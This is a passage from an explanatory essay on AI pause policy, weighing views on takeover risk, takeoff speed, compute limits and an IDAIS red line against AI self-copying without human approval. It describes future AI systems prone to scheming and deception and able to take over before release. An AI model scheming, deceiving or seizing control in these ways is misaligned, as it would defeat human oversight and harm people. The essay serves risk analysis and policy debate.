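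A long calm could also leave people unprepared. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models, so safety methods developed during the calm might not work on it. He also expects that the new kind of AI won't be released before it can take over, so outsiders would get no warning. Even an acceleration within the present paradigm might be hard to see, since 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves.

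### What a pause would have to stop

These views differ on what a pause should stop. If the greatest danger is takeover by slow-learning AIs, a pause has to stop developers from building stronger language models, and it has to start soon. A limit on compute would suit this purpose, because large data centres are easy to find and the present loop can't run without them. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume development as fast as technology allows, so they describe what a pause would be meant to prevent. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* includes a deliberate slowdown, with a pause at about the level of top human experts.

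If Nesov is right, a partial pause could be risky. If governments stopped larger language models but let people keep looking for new learning algorithms, they could find one while the available AIs were still too weak to handle it well. Work on strong continual learning would be the research most worth stopping. Nesov doesn't call the slow regime safe. He prefers it only as long as the world is heading for takeoff unprepared, so his argument is not an objection to a pause that covers every route to takeoff.

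Byrnes doubts that such a pause is possible. He thinks the dangerous research is done by people who experiment with toy models and publish the results. Once they succeed, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the new kind of AI, so knowing where the giant data centres are would help only slightly. Campaigns against language models might even help the researchers who want to replace them, since those researchers can present their work as the safer alternative. Byrnes would still like AGI to come later, but he sees more value in doing safety research well ahead of time.

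Pausing training while chip production continued would have another drawback. If the world's compute grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, a discovery made after a five-year pause would have more than five times as much hardware available as one made at the start. Limiting chip production as well would avoid this, but it would be much worse for everyone who uses AI for other purposes.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks. Stronger institutions would help during a slow regime, when there are years to use them. They would help much less in a takeoff lasting weeks, unless they had already secured the computers and laboratories a new AI would need.

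The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about fixed red lines, but almost all favoured transparency measures. One problem is that a precise threshold tends to miss the danger it is meant to capture. For example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) declared in a statement issued in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In the slow regime, a company could obey this rule by having people approve a new model every two months. With strong continual learning, people would have to approve changes to every working copy, perhaps several times a day.
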